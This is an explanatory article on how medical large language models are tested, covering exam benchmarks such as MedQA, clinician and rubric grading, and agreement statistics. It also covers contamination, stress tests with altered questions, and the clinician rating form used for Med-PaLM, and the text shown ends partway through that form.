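# How medical large language models are evaluated: exam questions, clinicians' judgement and tests of generalisation

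## Medical language models and the ways they are tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It can use this ability to answer questions, summarise documents or hold a conversation. A medical LLM is one that developers have trained further on medical text or instructions, or have built into a product for medical use. Most began as general models with no medical specialisation, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. The model a developer starts from is called the base model. The natural test of the extra training is whether the medical version does better than its base model at something a doctor or patient needs.

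### Two kinds of further training

Continual pre-training uses the same method that first trained the base model. Developers feed in raw text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each token, given all the tokens before it. After "she takes warfarin for atrial", a model trained on enough cardiology notes will give most of its probability to "fibrillation". The aim, according to *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), is for the model to learn the terminology, syntax and reasoning patterns of clinical writing. Because the text contains no requests, this training does little to teach the model how to respond to them.

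Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of requests and suitable responses. The model again learns to predict tokens, but now it predicts those of the response, given the request. With enough pairs, it learns to usually produce what is requested.

A developer can both continue a model's pre-training on medical text and tune it on instructions. In *Me-LLaMA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) continued the pre-training of Llama 2 on 129 billion tokens of journal articles, hospital notes and general text, then tuned the model on about 214,000 instruction samples. The pre-training ran on 160 high-end graphics processors and the tuning on eight. Most earlier medical LLMs in their comparison had gone through only one of these stages. Meditron had only the pre-training, while MedAlpaca and ChatDoctor had only the tuning. Models called "medical LLMs" can therefore be expected to fail in different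 ways. A model with only the pre-training may have extensive knowledge of cardiology but still give a long, unfocused answer when a doctor asks for two lines, while one with only the tuning may answer in perfect form but have little more medical knowledge than its base model.

### What clinicians and patients ask for

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests by how much they leave to the model. At the low end, the model explains what an MRI scan is or extracts the medication list from a discharge note. Further up, it advises a doctor on whether an MRI is appropriate for a particular patient, or gathers earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for signature.

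Clinicians mostly want help with simpler tasks, such as finding and summarising information. In *MEDALIGN*, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) had 15 clinicians write instructions for an imagined assistant with access to patient records. Of the 983 distinct instructions, 667 asked it to retrieve or summarise something, and only 33 asked for help with a diagnosis. Stanford's ChatEHR, a working product of this kind, answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and summarises charts (Stanford University, *AI lets clinicians ‘chat’ with medical records*, 2025). In 106,942 physician queries to general-purpose tools, by contrast, Qiu (2025) found mainly research use, with a growing share of clinical support.

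In an OpenAI survey of US adults who had recently used AI for their health, 55% had used it to check or explore symptoms, 48% to have medical terms or instructions explained, and 44% to ask about treatment options, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*.

### Following a clinical instruction

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman has a urinary infection, and her doctor is considering trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The doctor types, "In no more than two sentences, tell me whether any of her current medicines is a problem with this antibiotic, and which." Her long record shows that in January her only regular medicine was amlodipine, for blood pressure, and that in March she started warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin, which raises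 the risk of bleeding.

Clinical instruction-following means doing what the clinician or patient asked, in the form they asked for, correctly and with the information available. An answer can fail any one of these four requirements while meeting the others.

| Answer | Addresses the request | Keeps to the form | Uses the record | Medically right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, warfarin. Together they raise her risk of bleeding." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
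| Six paragraphs on urinary infections, with a correct warning about her warfarin in the fifth | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "No. She takes warfarin, but it does not interact with this antibiotic." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "No. She takes only amlodipine, which does not interact with it." | Yes | Yes | No | True of amlodipine, wrong for her |

The six-paragraph essay is correct but doesn't follow the instruction. The answer that says warfarin is harmless does exactly what the instruction asked, but it could put the patient in hospital. The amlodipine answer is harder to judge because every medical statement in it would be acceptable in a textbook.

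Researchers define the term differently. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) counts task scope, formatting, earlier turns of the conversation and safety rules among the constraints a model must follow. In *ClinFusion*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for medical instruction-following because, they argue, medical fine-tuning often degrades this skill. Their score is the percentage of answers whose format matches a prescribed pattern, which a program can check. It measures only formatting, one of the four constraints, so the harmless-warfarin answer gets full marks.

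*MedMT-Bench* (2026), which tests models on long medical conversations, includes ambiguous or professionally incorrect requests that a model should query instead of blindly carrying out. If the doctor had ordered a prescription for the antibiotic without asking about interactions, a model that only wrote the prescription would have followed the instruction badly.

### One request in four test formats

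To turn the case into a multiple-choice item, an examiner would ask which antibiotic for a urinary infection is most likely to raise the risk of bleeding in a 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin. The options might be nitrofurantoin, fosfomycin, pivmecillinam and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, with the last as the correct answer. A program compares the model's choice with the answer key, and accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. The best-known set of these items is MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam.

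Multiple-choice testing is cheap and repeatable, involves no disagreement between raters, and shows whether the model can pick out the interaction. But the examiner has already found the warfarin in the record and put it in the question, so the model doesn't have to find it. The model also writes nothing, so the test doesn't show whether it would ramble, and a random guess has a one in four chance of being right. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) write in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that such tests capture factual recall more than usefulness in practice. They also warn of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, which becomes more likely once a benchmark is public.

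**In a free-text test with an expert rating**, the model gets the doctor's request and the record, and writes its own answer. A clinician then marks the answer correct or incorrect, or gives it a score. The clinician can check all four parts of instruction-following, but only if they also read the record. Someone who sees only the amlodipine answer can't tell that it is out of date. A mark of "incorrect" alone also doesn't show which part went wrong.

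McKinney and colleagues call human review within a clinical workflow the gold standard, but note that it scales poorly and that reviewers may not reach consensus. Medical errors also often appear in plausible language and seemingly coherent reasoning, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), so reviewers who rate by general impression can miss them.

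In a **head-to-head comparison**, the rater sees two answers to the same request, ideally without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. People often find this easier than giving a score, and it can distinguish between two answers that would both have been marked "correct". However, it cannot show whether either answer is good enough. A rater comparing the harmless-warfarin answer with the amlodipine answer may still pick one as better.

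The preference may also rest on style. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen models further on German medical text. They tested each model at 18 points during training, by exam accuracy and by having a language model compare its answers with the original model's. The preference score reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. When the same judge scored qualities separately, the scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept rising until the end of training. Only six models gave usable curves in both formats, and the difference in timing between preference and exam accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). It is therefore better read as a tendency than as a measured lag, but it is still a good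 reason not to rely on preferences alone.

An answer can be graded against a rubric. A clinician writes criteria for this request and assigns points to each, as OpenAI's HealthBench does on a large scale. The rubric might give 5 points for naming warfarin as the problem, 4 for saying that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and 2 for keeping to two sentences, and subtract 6 for calling the combination safe. The good answer scores 11 out of 11, the essay gets 9, and the answer that calls warfarin harmless gets minus 4.

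The breakdown shows where an answer failed, which a single verdict does not. But the weights are a matter of opinion. If the two-sentence limit were worth ten points instead of two, the essay would drop to 9 out of 19. An answer loses no points for an error that the writer of the criteria did not foresee, such as an invented allergy. Graders still have to interpret answers, for example by deciding whether the "No" in the amlodipine answer, which never mentions warfarin, counts as calling the combination safe. Writing new criteria for every case is also expensive.

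Clinicians have limited time to grade free-text answers, so researchers increasingly use a model grader, a language model that scores or compares answers in a person's place. McKinney and colleagues advise choosing a grader from a different family than the models being tested, because models can strongly prefer the outputs of their own family. They also advise having people check a sample of the grader's results. In one such check, reported in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three physicians independently graded 108 answers on the same criteria as the model grader, without seeing its ratings or knowing which model had written each answer.

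### Turning judgements into numbers

**Win rate** is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which one model's answer is preferred. Suppose raters compare models A and B on ten requests, prefer A five times and B three times, and call two ties. If ties are excluded, A's win rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If each tie counts as half a win, it is 6/10, or 60%. If a tie counts as no win, it is 50%, which makes the models look even. A win rate means little without the rule for ties, and it also depends on the opponent.

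**Cohen's kappa** measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two doctors mark the same 100 answers. Both mark 45 correct and 35 incorrect. The first doctor alone accepts another 15, and the second alone accepts another 5. They agree on 80 answers, so p_o is 0.80. The first doctor accepts 60% of the answers and the second accepts 50%, so by chance they would agree on a proportion of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

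Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, a well-known problem that Ye and colleagues also mention. Suppose the two doctors now review a better model. Both accept 85 answers, both reject 5, and each alone accepts 5 more. They agree on 90 of the 100 answers, more than before. But because each doctor accepted 90% of the answers, chance agreement has risen to 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Studies should therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa.

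**Kendall's tau** similarly measures agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that two raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one doctor ranks four answers A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, they disagree on two of the six pairs (A and B, and C and D) and agree on the other four, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and a modified version adjusts for ties.

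Word-overlap scores do not need a rater. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest series of words that an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer, and bases the score on its length. A correct answer can therefore score badly if it is worded differently, and a wrong answer can score very well if it copies the reference but adds a "not".

### Three meanings of "does it generalise?"

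A model that does well on one test may or may not do well elsewhere, and "elsewhere" can mean three separate things.

Generalisation can mean handling new tasks. A model that picks the right antibiotic from a list may be poor at summarising a chart. Xie and colleagues complained that developers had tested most medical LLMs on question answering alone, and tested their own on 12 datasets covering six kinds of task, including summarisation and finding the names of medical concepts in a text.

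Generalisation can mean working well at new institutions. Hospitals differ in their patients, their abbreviations and the way they lay out a medication list, and a model developed at one hospital may have become too closely fitted to that hospital's data. External validation checks for this by testing the model on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data. A second exam benchmark cannot replace this check, because exam questions are much the same whichever hospital the model is meant for.

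Generalisation can also mean performance on subjects outside medicine, where the concern is that further training on a narrow range of text can weaken abilities the base model already had. To limit this, Xie and colleagues made a fifth of their pre-training text general, and Doll and colleagues blended the weights of each adapted model with those of the original to keep its ability to follow instructions. A hospital may not care whether its model can still discuss history, but keeping an answer to two sentences is also a general skill, and the doctor with the antibiotic question needs it.

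## MedQA and what a licensing-exam score shows

Doctors must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise in the United States. It consists largely of multiple-choice questions about short patient cases. MedQA, which Di Jin and colleagues released in 2020, is a collection of about 61,000 questions in the same style from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Researchers commonly use the English part to test medical models, according to *Relation-aware dynamic knowledge subgraph enhanced large language models*. The English part has 12,723 questions, and Jin's team reserved 1,273 of them for testing. Published scores are nearly always based on those 1,273 questions or a sample of them.

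A typical MedQA question gives the patient's age, complaint, history, examination findings and laboratory results, then asks for the most likely diagnosis, its cause or the best next step. In the version most researchers use, the model picks one of four options. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, so a model gets no credit for a good explanation, and a dangerous wrong answer counts the same as a harmless one.

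MedQA consists of practice questions, not items from the official exam. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, traced the ones they checked to three student question banks, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. Claims that a model has "passed the USMLE" therefore need some care. A score of 60% is roughly the pass mark of the real exam, but MedQA's questions may be easier or harder than the exam's.

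Researchers often use MedQA alongside MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, for example, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and other models on all three. MedMCQA has about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, many of them short tests of a single fact. In PubMedQA, the model reads a research abstract without its conclusion and answers the researchers' question with yes, no or maybe. This requires interpreting evidence more than recalling medicine. Experts labelled only 1,000 of the PubMedQA questions, and half of those form the test set.

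### Scores from 2022 to 2026

Google's Flan-PaLM, a general model, scored 67.6% on MedQA in December 2022, about 17 points above the previous best. Clinicians still found serious gaps in its free-text answers. Later models gained most of the remaining points on MedQA within two years.

| Model | Year | Accuracy on MedQA | Wrong answers out of 1,273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 67.6% | about 412 |
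| Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | 2023 | 86.5% | about 172 |
| Med-Gemini (Google) | 2024 | 91.1% | about 113 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 95% | 63 |
| Darwin (OpenEvidence) | 2026 | 100% | 0 |

Liu and colleagues got the o1 result by running the model themselves. The last result comes from OpenEvidence, a company whose medical search tool is popular with US doctors. Its Darwin model got the first perfect score on MedQA, as Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026).

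The rows are not strictly comparable, because each score reflects both a model and the procedure used to answer the questions. Google's researchers had Flan-PaLM answer each question several times and took the most common choice. Med-Gemini could search the web when its confidence in an answer was low. Some of the rise therefore came from better ways of using a model, though the models themselves also improved a great deal.

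*Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best models had overtaken human experts on MedQA by late 2024. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences between them mean little. MedQA reached that point well before Darwin, partly for statistical reasons and partly because of the questions themselves.

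### How finely a score can rank models

A test set is a sample. If Jin's team had collected a different 1,273 questions of the same kind, every model would have scored slightly differently. For a model that answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose a model gets 97% on 500 questions. The standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03/500), or 0.0076, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. The model made 15 mistakes, but its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to about 22 mistakes per 500 questions. Such a test cannot reliably rank models that score 96%, 97% and 98%. Using all 1,273 questions narrows the margin only to 0.9 points, and using 100 makes it much wider. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* tested DeepSeek R1 on 100 MedQA questions. The model scored 93%, which is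 compatible with a true accuracy of 88% to 98%, a range that includes the scores of both Med-Gemini and o1.

Comparing two models is more precise when both answer the same questions, because luck in the choice of questions affects both. The comparison then depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose model A gets 485 of 500 right and model B gets 480. Both fail on 8 questions, A alone fails on 7, and B alone fails on 12. If the models were equally good, each of those 19 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur about 36% of the time, so the one-percentage-point lead is little evidence that A is better.

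The way testers put the questions can affect a model's score far more than the sample of questions does. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of asking 21 models the same exam questions. An earlier protocol had included an example answer to show the format, which seemed to pull some models towards that answer. The new protocol removed the example and, where possible, restricted each model's output to the permitted answers. The average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, rose from 2.4% to 78.5% on the English version of the Polish final medical exam. The scores of most of the larger general models hardly changed. Neither Meditron nor Qwen had learned any medicine between the two tests, so their low scores had mostly reflected a failure to answer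 in the right format.

The change also reversed a ranking. The Polish model Bielik-11B was 16 points ahead of the much larger PLLuM-70B under the old protocol and slightly behind it under the new one. When two companies publish scores that each obtained with its own instructions, a difference of a point or two is very weak evidence that one model is better.

### Faults in the questions and the key

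A larger sample does not correct for faulty questions. When Google's researchers developed Med-Gemini, they had clinicians recheck the MedQA test set. The clinicians judged 7.4% of the questions unfit for evaluation because information was missing, the keyed answer was wrong or more than one reading was plausible. That is about 94 questions, more than o1 got wrong in total.

Liu and colleagues took the 63 questions that o1 had missed and looked up each one in its original question bank. Fourteen were missing a figure that a candidate needs. One of these refers to the missing figure, a diagram of pressure and volume in the heart. Another describes a woman with heartburn, a chronic cough and hand pain in winter, and asks for the cause of the heartburn, with no hint that anything is missing. The original included a chest scan showing scarring in the lungs, which points to a connective tissue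 disease. Without the scan, ordinary acid reflux is a reasonable guess.

Twelve more questions were ambiguous. The question banks had since corrected them, but MedQA still had the old versions. In one, a 3-month-old has a heart murmur and trouble feeding, and the options include a chromosome deletion and the mother's drinking during pregnancy. The question bank later added that the child's muscles go into spasm when someone takes her blood pressure, a sign of the low calcium that goes with the deletion. In another, a 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease has bacteria in her urine and keeps losing her keys. A reader of the MedQA version could mistake the forgetfulness for sudden confusion caused by an infection and choose an antibiotic. The corrected version attributes it to her known dementia, so she needs no treatment for the bacteria.

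That makes 26 faulty questions out of 63 apparent errors, or 41%. Removing them raises o1's score from 95.1% (1,210 of 1,273) to 97.0% (1,210 of 1,247), a gain larger than most differences between leading models. The new score is probably too high, however, because Liu and colleagues checked only the questions o1 got wrong. Faulty questions on which o1 matched the key still count as correct. Google's clinicians rejected roughly 94 questions, and o1 missed only 63 in total, so it must have matched the key on at least about 31 of those they rejected.

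The other 37 misses were real mistakes. In 11 of them, o1 gave too much weight to the wrong detail. For example, when a 76-year-old smoker was anaemic and losing weight, it focused on his past exposure to asbestos. Another 11 were errors about treatment, such as choosing an older antifungal drug over the one that guidelines recommend. Liu and colleagues tried three other models on the same 37 questions, and they got between 38% and 49% right. These scores are weak evidence of which model is best, because the questions were selected for o1's failures, but they do show that the models have different weaknesses.

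Neither o1 nor OpenAI's smaller o3-mini remarked on any of the 26 faults. The later GPT-5.2 noticed five missing figures and one ambiguity. A doctor would want a model to point out such faults, but multiple-choice scoring gives no credit for doing so.

A model that knew medicine perfectly but had never seen the test would be unlikely to get a perfect score on the original 1,273 questions, because the key is sometimes wrong and on some questions the model could only guess. If a strong model could work out the examiner's intended answer 80% of the time on just the 26 questions that Liu and colleagues identified, its chance of matching the key on all 26 would be 0.8²⁶, or about 0.3%. At 95% per question, the chance would still be only about 26%. This calculation simplifies by treating the questions as independent, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

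A developer can legitimately reach 100% on MedQA by correcting the answer key or dropping the faulty questions before testing. A perfect score is less reassuring if the model saw the answers in training or could look them up in a question bank during the test. On an uncorrected set, the last few points measure agreement with MedQA's mistakes. Readers therefore need to know which version of the questions the company used and what the model could search, more so for a perfect score than for one of 95%.

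### Contamination

MedQA is unusually exposed to contamination. Its questions came from public websites, where many still appear with worked explanations, and the dataset has been free to download since 2020. Companies train large models on much of the public web and seldom publish a list of what they used, so outsiders can't rule out that a particular model has seen the test and can rarely prove that it has.

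A model that has seen the test may have memorised a question and its answer, or it may have learned how examiners write from thousands of similar questions, including the 10,178 that Jin's team released for training. Medical students also practise with question banks, and this isn't considered cheating, but the exam is only one of many checks on a student. If a model's score partly reflects skill at exam questions, it will overstate how well the model would do with a patient, when there are no four options to choose from.

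Lasik and colleagues tried to measure models' exposure to exam questions directly, using 200 questions from each of three years of the Polish final exams for doctors and dentists. They asked models to pick out the original wording of a question from altered copies. A model that does so more often than chance has probably seen the text before. Their estimates of exposure were mostly below 20% and were not consistently lower for the 2026 exams than for the 2015 exams. If leaked questions explained the scores, the estimates should have been much lower for the newest exams.

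The method has limits. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, before anyone had sat the 2026 exams, yet the quiz estimated its exposure to them at between 13.5% and 18%. Either the examiners had reused old questions or the quiz gives false positives at about that rate. The quiz also tests only for exposure to the questions, not to the answers. Its results are fair evidence that memorised text doesn't explain how these models did on Polish exams, but they aren't direct evidence about MedQA, which has circulated among AI developers for years, unlike the Polish papers.

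### Experiments with altered questions

Another approach is to change a question so that a remembered answer no longer works but the medicine stays the same. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". If the correct option had been "Reassurance", for example, a model now had to choose "None of the other answers" instead. A clinician checked every altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

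All six models, which date from 2024 or early 2025, did worse on the altered version, by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's score fell least, from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama 3.3's fell most, from 55 to 29. With only 68 questions, the size of each fall is uncertain (for DeepSeek-R1, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 19 points), but all of the falls were too large to put down to chance. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained specifically to reason at length, had the smallest falls.

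The Polish experiment was much larger. Lasik and colleagues gathered 38,431 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, each with five options, and found 26,077 that they could alter in one of four ways:

- They replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct", much as Bedi and colleagues had done.
- Some original questions list several statements and offer combinations such as "1, 3 and 4". Here they removed the combinations, and the model had to name every true statement itself.
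- In questions with an option like "C and D are correct", they deleted that option and asked the model to pick all the correct ones.
- They took away the options altogether, so that the model had to write its own answer.

The best model in the study, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions, 47.0% on the first three kinds of alteration and 63.1% on the questions without options. A language model graded the written answers to the questions without options, and it appears to have been somewhat lenient. Of 743 answers that medical experts also judged, the model accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220. The results describe open models that a hospital could run on its own computers, because Lasik and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models.

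Scores fell most on the "none" questions. The table shows results from the English version of the Polish final medical exam alongside those from MedQA.

| Study | Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced by "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues, MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| Bedi and colleagues, MedQA | o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Bedi and colleagues, MedQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |
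| Lasik and colleagues, Polish exam in English | Qwen3.5-122B | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| Lasik and colleagues, Polish exam in English | Llama 3.3 70B | 82.6% | 14.1% |
| Lasik and colleagues, Polish exam in English | MedGemma-27B | 76.4% | 14.4% |

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied a wider range of changes to questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* that combine text with a medical image. *Nature Medicine* published the stress tests in June 2026. MedQA has no images, so the results don't transfer to it directly, but the format is otherwise the same.

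The simplest change was to remove the image, which lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions. A high score on the JAMA set evidently requires little ability to interpret images. Gu and colleagues then had clinicians pick out 175 NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer without the image, because the text contains little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about the same. The older GPT-4o scored lowest without the image, at 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, which was the best clinical behaviour among these models.

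Without the image, GPT-5 scored 37.7%, about 18 points above guessing. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options, one after another, with options from unrelated questions. The score fell to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and finally 20.0%, the level of guessing, so the original wrong options had been helping the model. It may have memorised the whole question, or it may have inferred which option the examiner had built the others around, as experienced candidates do. With the image, the same swaps made the questions easier, and the score rose to 90.9%.

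In another 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Still, 51.7% is far above guessing, so the model did change its answer to fit the new image about half the time.

Gu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points, which they take as a sign that it relied on where the correct answer usually appears. With the image, its score rose by 4.6 points, which they think may be random variation. The fall is weak evidence because it could be random variation too, since the two changes are similar in size, at ten and eight answers out of 175.

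A correct choice can also rest on bad reasoning. Gu and colleagues read the models' explanations and found descriptions of features that were not in the image, sometimes in support of the right answer. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier test of GPT-4 Vision on NEJM image questions in which roughly 30% of the answers scored as correct came with a flawed rationale.

### Is an altered question still the same task?

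A model that truly reasons could still do worse on the altered version of a question. Bedi and colleagues argue that it should do equally well on both, since the clinical reasoning hasn't changed, but most MedQA questions ask for the *most likely* diagnosis or the *best* next step. When the keyed answer is among the options, a candidate only needs to see that it beats the other three. When "none" replaces it, the candidate has to decide whether the best remaining option is good enough to count as correct, which is a harder judgement with a less certain answer. The clinician who checked 100 altered questions confirmed "none" as the right choice in only 68.

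The National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to produce the USMLE, advises its question writers against "none of the above" because it adds a difficulty that has nothing to do with medicine. Doctors would therefore probably lose points on these questions too, but nobody knows how many. Bedi and colleagues had no human participants. Medical experts graded written answers in the Polish study, and clinicians selected questions and rated the benchmarks in the image study, but neither study tested doctors on the altered questions to compare them with the models. The lack of this comparison is the largest gap in the evidence. If doctors' scores fell by 10 points where Llama 3.3's fell by 38, most of the model's fall would be a real weakness, but if doctors' scores fell by 30, the experiment would mainly have shown that the question format is difficult.

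Some of the falls can be examined without a human comparison. On the Polish exam, Llama 3.3 and MedGemma scored about 14% on the "none" questions, which had five options, so random guessing would have scored 20%. A model that scores below that must be biased against "none", probably because it is so seldom the right answer in the exams the model was trained on. This bias is a real flaw, and it could matter when a doctor asks which of several drugs is safe and none of them is, but it is different from a lack of medical knowledge.

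Conversely, a model that tends to choose "none" can get a misleadingly high score. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored 33.5% on the original questions of the Polish-language final exam and 61.0% after the substitution. Lasik and colleagues found that the model was prone to choosing "none" in Polish, so the higher score doesn't show better medical knowledge. In both studies "none" was the correct answer to every question of this type, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. A fairer design would mix in questions where "none" is an option but is wrong.

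Both teams tested Llama 3.3, and its results give a rough idea of how much the set-up matters. Its score fell from 81% to 43% on MedQA in Bedi and colleagues' study, and from 83% to 14% on the Polish exam in English in Lasik and colleagues' study. Bedi and colleagues let the model reason before it answered, whereas Lasik and colleagues generally restricted the output to the answer itself. Bedi and colleagues also had a clinician discard unsuitable questions. Lasik and colleagues sorted theirs with text-matching rules, which they say miss some cases, so some of their altered answer keys may be open to dispute. The exams also differ, and there is no way to tell how much each difference contributed.

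Altering the questions about lists of statements makes them harder because candidates can no longer eliminate options. Five statements allow 32 combinations of true and false, but the original question offers only five of them, so a candidate who is sure about two statements can often rule out all but one option. In the altered version, the candidate has to judge every statement correctly. Someone who judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently, will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Qwen3.5-122B's score on such questions in the Polish final medical exam fell from 84.0% to 62.8%, about what one would expect from a candidate with good but imperfect knowledge.

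That is still informative, because real patients don't come with options either. The altered questions show that the multiple-choice format contributes a good deal to a score of 80% or 90%. But DeepSeek-R1 still got 84% of the "none" questions right, which would be very hard to do by recalling familiar answers, so the results don't establish that models only match patterns and cannot reason. A fall in score isn't clear evidence of contamination either, because a model that had memorised the answer key word for word should easily detect that the right answer was missing.

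Without the images, the models still scored 14 to 18 points above chance on questions that clinicians had chosen because they could not be answered from the text. This result is the hardest to explain away because the right standard is chance, so it needs no comparison with doctors. An experienced doctor might also guess well from the options, but the score would then overstate the doctor's ability to read images too.

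### What exam questions are good for

Despite these problems, researchers keep using exam questions because, as Yang and colleagues point out, they can be scored automatically at any scale and without medical knowledge. In the Polish study, 21 models answered 38,431 questions each, about 800,000 answers in all, too many for clinicians to grade by hand. Six medical experts made 1,200 judgements to check the study's grading of written answers. Only 743 of these judgements were usable after the researchers removed invalid questions, missing labels and the judgements of one expert who disagreed too much with the others.

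Exam scores are also objective in a limited but useful sense. Two research groups using the same model, questions, instructions and settings should get nearly the same score, whichever model they favour. The answer key can contain errors, but everyone is marked against the same ones, and anyone can inspect and correct them. Liu and colleagues could audit MedQA because its questions have identifiable sources that someone still maintains. They could not audit MedMCQA in the same way, because its developers compiled it from assorted websites and books.

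This makes exam questions well suited to comparing versions of a model within a single project. To see whether another week of training has helped, a developer can test every saved version on the same questions overnight, as Doll and colleagues did with their German models. The instructions, answer key and contamination from the base model's training are then much the same for all versions, so most of the problems described above cancel out when the versions are compared.

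The strongest case for using MedQA to compare finished models is as a screening test. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model that scores below 60% might not deserve further clinical testing, much as a medical school would not send a student who had failed the written exam on to the wards. A low score is more informative than a high one, provided someone has checked that the model was answering in the right format. A model can get a good score in many ways without being useful to a doctor, but one that understood the instructions and still got most of the questions wrong probably lacks the knowledge.

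The leading commercial models passed that threshold years ago, so the exam is no longer useful for screening them. It is still useful for screening the small open models that hospitals might want to run on their own machines to keep patient data private. One such model, BioMistral-7B, averaged 30.6% across the Polish exams, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Even for these models, a pass only justifies further testing. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found a pronounced gap between models' exam scores and their accuracy on decisions drawn from real hospital data.

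## Med-PaLM and the rating of answers by clinicians

Flan-PaLM led on MedQA in late 2022, but that result did not show how well it would answer a question from the public that had no answer key, such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) therefore had clinicians rate the model's written answers. They had posted a first version under the same title in 2022, and their rating form became an early template for evaluation by experts.

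### The questions, the raters and the form

The team picked 140 questions at random from three collections. A hundred came from HealthSearchQA, a set of 3,173 common health questions it had gathered from a search engine. Another 20 were questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and the last 20 were about medicines. Some of the collections already had reference answers, but librarians or automated tools had often written them, so the team asked a panel of clinicians to write new ones.

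Each question had three answers, one from a clinician, one from Flan-PaLM and one from Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM with some further medical training. A different panel of nine clinicians, based in the United States, Britain and India, rated the answers without knowing their source. Five people in India with no medical background also rated them. Only one clinician and one layperson rated each answer.

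The clinicians' form had 12 questions:

- One asked whether the answer agreed with the scientific consensus, went against it, or concerned a matter on which no clear consensus exists.
- Two asked how severe the harm could be if someone acted on the answer, from none to death, and how likely it was.
- Six asked for signs of correct and incorrect reading of the question, recall of facts and reasoning. Correct and incorrect signs had separate questions because a long answer can contain both.
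- Two asked whether the answer contained anything it shouldn't, and whether it left out anything it should have included.
- One asked about bias, meaning information that is wrong or inapplicable for a particular group, such as advice that suits only one sex.

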